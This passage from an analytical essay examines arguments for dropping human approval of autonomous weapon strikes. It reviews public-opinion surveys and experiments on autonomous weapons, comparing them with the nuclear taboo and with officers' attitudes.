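Carns's reason, the American doctrine and Google's change of policy all cite rivals. The full argument is roughly that rivals will let machines attack without human approval, which will give them an advantage over anyone who waits for it. We must not accept that disadvantage, the argument goes, so we must be ready to stop requiring approval too.

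Some evidence supports the first premise. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. If the report is right, one rival has already stopped requiring human approval, at least on some flights. However, the incident provides little evidence about the second premise, because killing three civilians, which human control is supposed to prevent, gained Russia no obvious military advantage.

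The second premise is true only in some situations. An army gains nothing from removing the operator if it can defeat jamming in another way. Drones can complete an attack that an operator has already approved, and both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A government that argues "adversaries won't care" therefore also has to show that these alternatives fail for the missions it has in mind.

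Even if both premises are true, they show only that keeping the rule has serious disadvantages. Suppose dropping human approval of strikes would raise an army's wrong strikes from 40 to 60, but keeping it would lose a defensive line with 5,000 people living behind it. The army may be right to drop approval there. The danger to the 5,000 people would justify this, and that danger would be the same if the enemy approved every strike by hand but had more shells, so the enemy's lack of scruples isn't itself a reason. The families or farmers hit in the 20 additional strikes have done nothing to lose their protection, whatever the other side's drones do.

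Many practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that it is too risky to let legal and ethical safeguards slow their own side down, since the enemies of Britain and NATO do not feel bound by them. Without a further premise, the same reasoning would permit shelling hospitals if the enemy did so and gained by it. Most officers would refuse, because they think the rule against shelling hospitals binds them whatever the enemy does. They could answer that C is a lesser rule, adopted for its effects, and that an army may suspend it when the effects change. That answer is plausible, but it depends on a view about what kind of rule C is, and the rivals' behaviour does not support that view.

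Some rules depend on what the other side does. Many countries that accepted the 1925 ban on gas reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A government could treat C the same way by building drones able to attack without an operator, keeping that mode switched off, and promising not to use it first. Carns's wish to have the ability in reserve is compatible with such a promise, although he is not reported to have made one. But an attack without an operator is much harder to recognise than a gas attack, so a government might retaliate against a breach that never happened.

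If fear of rivals is the real reason for relaxing the rule, both sides may prefer that everyone keep it rather than that everyone drop it, since neither would gain an advantage and fewer strikes might go wrong. That reason then favours an agreement that binds both sides. The Lieber Institute reports that American diplomats oppose a fixed standard partly because adversaries would face no such constraint. Their position is consistent if cheating would go undetected. But a government that holds it for this reason, and not because it wants the weapons anyway, should be eager to develop ways of detecting cheating, such as tamper-proof records of who approved each attack that inspectors could examine afterwards.

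## What surveys and experiments show

Researchers have surveyed the public about autonomous weapons since 2013, and in most of the countries surveyed, more people oppose the weapons than support them. To predict whether the rule of human control will last, we also need to know whether those opponents would still object if the weapons improved or a rival deployed them first.

### Moral conviction and outcomes

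*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of a person's attitude to autonomous weapons depends on whether she holds it with moral conviction, and on whether she cares about the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using it.

Moral conviction is the extent to which people see their own attitude as based on morality, according to *Values in Context*. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who also ran the cockpit experiment on automation bias, has studied it for years. *Attitude Moralization*, which she wrote with Wisneski and Brandt, notes that people differ in how much conviction they attach to their attitudes, and that the difference has consequences. For example, people with strong moral conviction tend to resist pressure from majorities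 and authorities. But the measure only records how people see their own attitude, so someone can score highly on a view that is badly mistaken.

*Morally Opposed?*, an earlier draft by Horowitz and Maxey (2020), named four types of reaction. The names suggest how an opponent of each type might reason and what would presumably change her mind.

| Type | Why she opposes autonomous weapons | What might change her mind |
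|---|---|---|
| Moral instinct | It is wrong for a machine to decide to kill | Little or nothing |
| Moral outcome | The weapons would kill too many civilians | Proof that they kill fewer |
| Operational outcome | The weapons would not work well in battle | Proof that they do |
| Technology sceptic | She distrusts such machines, without a strong moral view | Getting used to them |

Only the first type objects in principle. The second objects on moral grounds, perhaps passionately, but her objection depends on the circumstances. Moral conviction alone is therefore not evidence that someone considers human control a fixed moral rule.

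Horowitz and Maxey tested their categories in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common and that opponents had a mixture of reasons. Some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

### What the polls count

The best-known polls are those the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned from Ipsos, a market research company. In late 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries how they felt about weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention". According to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019), 61% opposed using them in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition was strongest in Turkey (78%) and South Korea (74%). India was the only country where more people supported the weapons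 than opposed them, by 50% to 37%, and Israelis were evenly divided.

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them choose several. Two thirds said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", or about 40% of everyone surveyed. But 54% of opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% worried about technical failures. Many people must have chosen both a reason that better engineering could remove and one that it couldn't. The poll doesn't show which of these reasons alone would keep them opposed.

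Opposition had been lower in January 2017, at 56%. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign at the time, concluded that public sentiment was "hardening". Ipsos had since revised the question slightly and added three countries, but opposition in those three averaged 61%, so adding them doesn't explain the increase. Opinion changed more in some individual countries. Opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and by 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. The samples in these three countries represented mainly richer people with internet access, and the two smaller samples had a wide margin of error. Still, if opinion in China really changed that much in 23 months, it could change back.

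Other questions produced different results. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 73% of people in ten EU countries told the polling company YouGov in October 2019 that their government should work towards a ban. In Britain, 21% supported using autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, but 41% of respondents in a later survey, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), thought the weapons would be very or fairly beneficial. British opinion may not have changed between the two surveys, because a person can think a weapon would benefit an army and still oppose its use.

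Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing such weapons, and strong support rose from about 12% to 25%.

The difference between Gallup's 39% and the 24% of Americans who supported autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll doesn't show that Americans are getting used to these weapons, because the questions were different. Gallup asked about developing weapons, whereas Ipsos asked about using them. Gallup also asked about AI-enabled weapons, which could include a drone that an operator aims with the help of recognition software. Someone who accepts C, the rule that a person approves each attack, could have supported such a weapon.

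### Six uses of AI in nine countries

A better test of whether people care about human control is to ask the same people about several uses of AI that differ in how much the machine decides. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch did this in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. Three uses, such as recommending safe evacuation routes, did not directly involve killing. The other three did: identifying potential targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a "defense system" that automatically detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

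In every country, people liked the automatic defence system least. Approval also fell more sharply when AI took over the final decision in a lethal use than in a non-lethal one, so respondents particularly disliked the combination of automation and killing, not simply one or the other.

Although the automatic system was the least popular, people in eight of the nine countries seem, on average, to have been neutral or leaned slightly towards accepting it. Jungherr and colleagues write that its average fell below the midpoint of their scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. They give the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint between 1 and 7 is 4, and they must have used 4 for this comparison because 3.89 is above 3.5. If so, the average in each of the other eight countries was at least 4.

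Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap between this result and the majorities that Ipsos found. Jungherr and colleagues described a system that defends and destroys "enemy units", while Ipsos described "lethal" weapons that attack targets and told people that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' moral implications. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and several years of news about drones may also have changed some minds.

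Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed that a machine must never make life-or-death decisions unless a human controls it, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical standards, and that using them is morally unacceptable. They then calculated how strongly this and other attitudes were associated with support for military AI, on a common scale where zero means no association. The figure for principled opposition was −0.02 for all six uses together and −0.17 for the automatic lethal system alone. The belief that AI benefits society had a much stronger association with support even for that system, at 0.74.

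People who object in principle to machines that kill do not usually object to software that reads satellite photographs or proposes targets. This is consistent with C, since a person can still make the decision. Public concern about autonomous weapons may therefore do little to restrain decision-support systems, even when an officer spends only 20 seconds approving each proposal.

The −0.17 association is exploratory and needs further testing, because Jungherr and colleagues had not planned that analysis when they preregistered their study. They expect that the association would have been stronger for an attacking weapon. Their measure also may not separate moral principle from concern about consequences, because someone who thinks autonomous weapons would kill too many civilians could sincerely agree that using them is morally unacceptable.

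People who saw AI as more dangerous were also more willing to let armies use it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their own country can't go without a dangerous technology, or may simply consider AI important. A simpler explanation is that some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement. That habit would make perceived risk and support appear related, and would also hide part of the connection between principled opposition and low support.

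### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) describes an experiment close to the invented example of an army that hits 40 wrong targets with human approval and 10 without it. The researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which the commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot selects the target, or an autonomous drone, whose program selects it. Either drone might hit civilians mistaken for insurgents.

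The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and told each group something different about the risk. They presented the error rates as data from earlier operations and kept them low enough to be believable, guided partly by figures suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian. Then they asked which drone the commander should use. The first percentage in the table is the one they report, and the other three are calculated from their odds ratios for the differences between groups.

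| What people read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Modestly higher with the remote-controlled drone | About 61% |
| Much higher with the remote-controlled drone | About 66% |

Some of the initial opposition came from beliefs about accuracy. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who read nothing about error rates, people put the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. In the first survey, most of those who preferred the pilot and had read nothing about the risk said in their own words that he would make fewer mistakes.

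However, about 87% still chose the pilot when both drones were equally accurate. Even a very slight preference for a human decision settles the choice when nothing else separates the two options, so this figure doesn't show how strong the support for human control is. In the earlier calculation, *d* was how bad it is to leave the human out, as a fraction of how bad it is to strike a wrong target. Anyone with a *d* above zero would choose the pilot at equal risk. The jump to 61% shows that roughly half the respondents had a *d* above zero but too small to outweigh a modest difference in accuracy.

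About a third chose the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. These people are the best candidates for the moral-instinct type, but some of them may not have believed the error rates because they distrust the technology. The difference between 61% and 66% is also weak evidence of a real effect, because with about 200 people in each group, chance alone often produces a five-point gap.

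The same team, joined by the researcher Anja Dahlmann, later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes it. Most earlier experiments had surveyed only Americans, and the enemy was often a terrorist group, which might have made any weapon seem more acceptable. This time some respondents read about terrorists and others about an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of errors had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. The part of the public's objection that depends on the risk of errors is therefore not just American. Support was highest in China.

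### Responsibility and dignity

The philosophers' two best-known objections that do not depend on accuracy influenced respondents much less. In the 2022 experiment in which Americans chose between the two drones, one group read that both were equally risky and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This assurance did not make the autonomous drone more popular, as it should have if people opposed autonomous drones because nobody could be held responsible.

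This isn't because people thought accountability would be the same for both drones. In another survey, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 57% of 1,037 Americans said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% said it would be harder to hold someone morally responsible. But those who believed this were no more likely than others to prefer the pilot. The assurance was also a weak test, because an officer could be held accountable for a strike by either drone, and people may not have believed that he would be.

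A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked the same people about dignity, and 836 replied. The questions were whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that carried out executions in prisons would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who agreed more strongly with these ideas were more likely to have chosen the pilot. But many of them seemed willing to set the concern aside when the autonomous drone was even modestly less likely to hit civilians.

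Most people may not think about the problem in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by a piloted drone and death by an autonomous one, although 41% considered the autonomous killing less ethical. Some respondents wrote that a human should make the decision to kill, or that computers lack compassion. They seem to have objected on principle, but not because of the dignity of the person who dies.

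An older poll supports the same conclusion. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, a Canadian group, 71% of respondents wanted their own country to use remote-controlled weapons rather than autonomous ones, but only 60% would rather be attacked by the remote-controlled kind, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. If death by machine is a special wrong to the victim, we might expect people to care more about human control when they imagine being the victim, but these respondents cared less. However, the poll was open to volunteers, and some may have had practical reasons for their answers, such as hoping that a machine would be easier to fool.

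These findings don't refute the arguments from responsibility or dignity, which can be sound even if few people have thought of them. But campaigners have little evidence that either argument will keep public opinion steady once machines become more accurate.

### Does a prompt reveal conscience or distort it?

Researchers have argued since 2016 about how to interpret experiments on public attitudes to autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the first national survey of these attitudes in 2013. She asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the weapons, without giving them reasons for or against, and 55% opposed them. People who were unsure mostly preferred caution, according to openDemocracy. Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words and sorted the explanations by theme. Good Authority reports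 that "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" were three of the four most common themes among opponents.

Michael Horowitz repeated Carpenter's question in an online experiment but gave some participants more information. Among those who received none, 48% opposed developing autonomous weapons and 38% supported it. Support rose to 61% among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives, compared with 41% among those who read that the weapons would be used to attack and would work no better. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, which campaigners had cited as a legal reason to ban them.

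Carpenter objected that Horowitz had led people towards an answer by presenting possible advantages as facts without mentioning machines that ran out of control or killed bystanders. In her view, conscience is what people consider right, and the experiment measured when they would set it aside as inconvenient. She compared the experiment to asking about torture in a ticking-bomb story in which torture is certain to work. More people then say they support torture, but this doesn't prove that they had no moral objection to it.

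Horowitz replied that he had set out to test whether opinion depended on context and had never claimed to measure conscience directly. He argued that people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled view until politicians, officers or campaigners give them one, and that a real debate would be full of prompts. Questions without prompts also have a problem, since a person who dislikes all weapons will say she opposes autonomous ones. He had not tested the effect of bad news about the weapons because Carpenter's survey had already shown that people opposed them, and he expected bad news to increase the opposition.

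Horowitz's method is better for predicting what would happen if a government campaigned for autonomous weapons, while Carpenter's is better for finding out what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. Neither method shows what people would think after hearing both sides and having time to consider.

Her objection is also much stronger against some prompts than others. The promise of protecting one's own troops gives people an incentive to relax a rule that protects somebody else, and so does Gallup's question about a rival. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people learned from the error rates how many civilians would die, which is what many of them had said worried them. Civilian deaths are a moral consideration, so people who change their answer because of them are applying their principle to new facts.

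Carpenter's own results support this reading. She rightly counted concern for civilians as a moral reason, but that concern could favour an autonomous weapon if the weapon were more accurate. Respondents who answered "humanity" may or may not have meant a concern that greater accuracy could satisfy.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a preprint based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, reports that people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they read that rivals or allies were already developing them, even though this news contained no evidence that machines are safer. The news did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can consistently want their country to have a weapon if others have it and also want a treaty under which nobody has it. So a government that cites public fear of rivals as a reason to drop human control should not assume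 that the public opposes an agreement.

### How firm are other weapon taboos?

If public opposition to autonomous weapons is unusually easy to shift, that would count against C being socially robust. But it may not be unusual, since experiments suggest that opposition to using nuclear weapons also shifts with the circumstances. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with nuclear or conventional weapons. When both were equally likely to work, only about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. When it was twice as likely to work but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100, 39% still preferred it. In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans would support a nuclear strike that killed two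 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

Later researchers found more resistance to using nuclear weapons, although these results make the nuclear taboo look weak. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to each compare ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. The strikes differed at random in the type of weapon, the chance of success (95% or 65%) and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Because every weapon appears with every combination of success and casualties, researchers can separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects.

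Casualties influenced Americans' choices most. But even when casualties and the odds of success were the same, Americans preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had only moderate odds, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

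Allison and colleagues think that people use a weapon's category as a moral shortcut. They also suggest that nuclear weapons received less support than in the earlier experiments because respondents had more alternatives. Respondents may also have feared retaliation, since China and Russia could strike back with nuclear weapons, whereas the Syrian terrorists had no arsenal yet. Allison and colleagues note that earlier experiments found less support for nuclear strikes on enemies who had nuclear weapons.

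They did not include autonomous weapons. In the drone experiment, people preferred the pilot when the risk was equal, which suggests that they also use "autonomous" as a shortcut, but a modest advantage was enough to overcome that preference for many people. This doesn't show that the taboo is weaker than the nuclear one, because the autonomous drone spared civilians, while the nuclear strike only had a better chance of destroying a factory. A fairer comparison would offer people an autonomous drone that was no safer for civilians but more likely to hit the camp.

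The nuclear experiments also show how much survey answers can differ from what governments do. Large shares of the American public have said they would support using nuclear weapons in a hypothetical war, but no American president has used one since 1945. This restraint does not seem to depend on most voters opposing nuclear use in surveys. Similarly, a public that accepts autonomous drones in a survey would not force a reluctant army to use them.

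Public opposition in peacetime does not guarantee restraint in war. American advisers in the early 1920s expected the public to reject unlimited submarine warfare, but the public did not stop the campaign that the United States began in 1941.

### What soldiers think

Officers' opinions may matter more than the public's, since officers write the procedures and decide which rules to take seriously. They also know more about weapons than most civilians. In Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, opposition to autonomous weapons was especially high among the highly educated, the well informed and people in the military, according to openDemocracy. This suggests that the opposition does not come only from watching films about robots. But the sample probably included few serving officers, and most of the drones that have since made autonomy attractive did not exist in 2013.

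Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at two American war colleges about AI-enhanced weapons. He reported in 2023 that they could support using such weapons without trusting them. This makes sense for an officer who expects to face an enemy with the same technology. Distrust among military professionals may therefore not stop them from giving up human control.

According to Allison and colleagues, an experiment Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2021 showed that public opposition makes military officers wary of recommending force. A related study found that polling data changed senior politicians' views on international questions. If these effects carry over to autonomous weapons, polls could influence the norm they measure. A widely reported survey showing that people will accept more accurate machines might make officers less cautious, even before such machines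 exist.

Surveys of officers can't replace records of what officers do. An officer may sincerely say that a person must check every target, then approve 50 targets in half an hour because his unit has no time for longer checks.

### What a hypothetical question cannot show

People in an experiment have no reason to doubt the error rates the researchers give them, but in a war the figures usually come from the army that wants to use the weapon. In 1991, for example, the US Army claimed far more success for its Patriot missiles than a congressional report found. The 61% who chose the more accurate drone might have chosen differently if an army spokesman had announced the numbers and a human rights group had disputed them.

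People also react differently to an event than to a statistic. Psychologists have found that people forgive errors by humans more readily than errors by machines. The first widely reported massacre by an autonomous weapon could therefore turn the public against all such weapons, including some that had saved lives. If autonomous weapons successfully defended a city, public support for them might grow. We can't know from a survey taken before either event how long the change in opinion would last.

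Most of the people in these experiments were in no danger from the drones they chose. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine, where both sides use drones every day, and the experiment with the Nigerian scenario did not survey Nigerians. An American who gives up a human decision for greater accuracy may be choosing as the villagers in that scenario would, but she could also be accepting a risk for them that they would refuse. This matters because one way to tell whether a change corrects a rule or erodes it is to ask whether the people who bear the risk could accept the change.

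The questions also don't distinguish well between versions of the human control rule. Ipsos asked about weapons that attack without human intervention and mentioned no limits. The drone experiment compared a pilot who picks the target with a program that picks it, so people could choose C or full autonomy. They could not choose B, the version many governments now defend, in which humans set and limit the targets, place and time of an attack. Someone who rejects a drone that may hunt anywhere might accept one that attacks only tanks in a single valley for an hour. Another person might stop demanding C if she learned that the operator has two seconds to look at the screen.

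A more useful experiment would first measure the strength of people's moral convictions and ask their reasons. It would then ask them to choose between a pilot with time to check, a pilot without it, a drone with strict limits and a drone with none, gradually varying the error rates to find when they changed their minds. If people with strong convictions about the machine itself kept choosing the pilot while the others switched, that would strongly support Horowitz and Maxey's theory. Asking the same people again a year later would show whether their answers were stable enough to predict anything.
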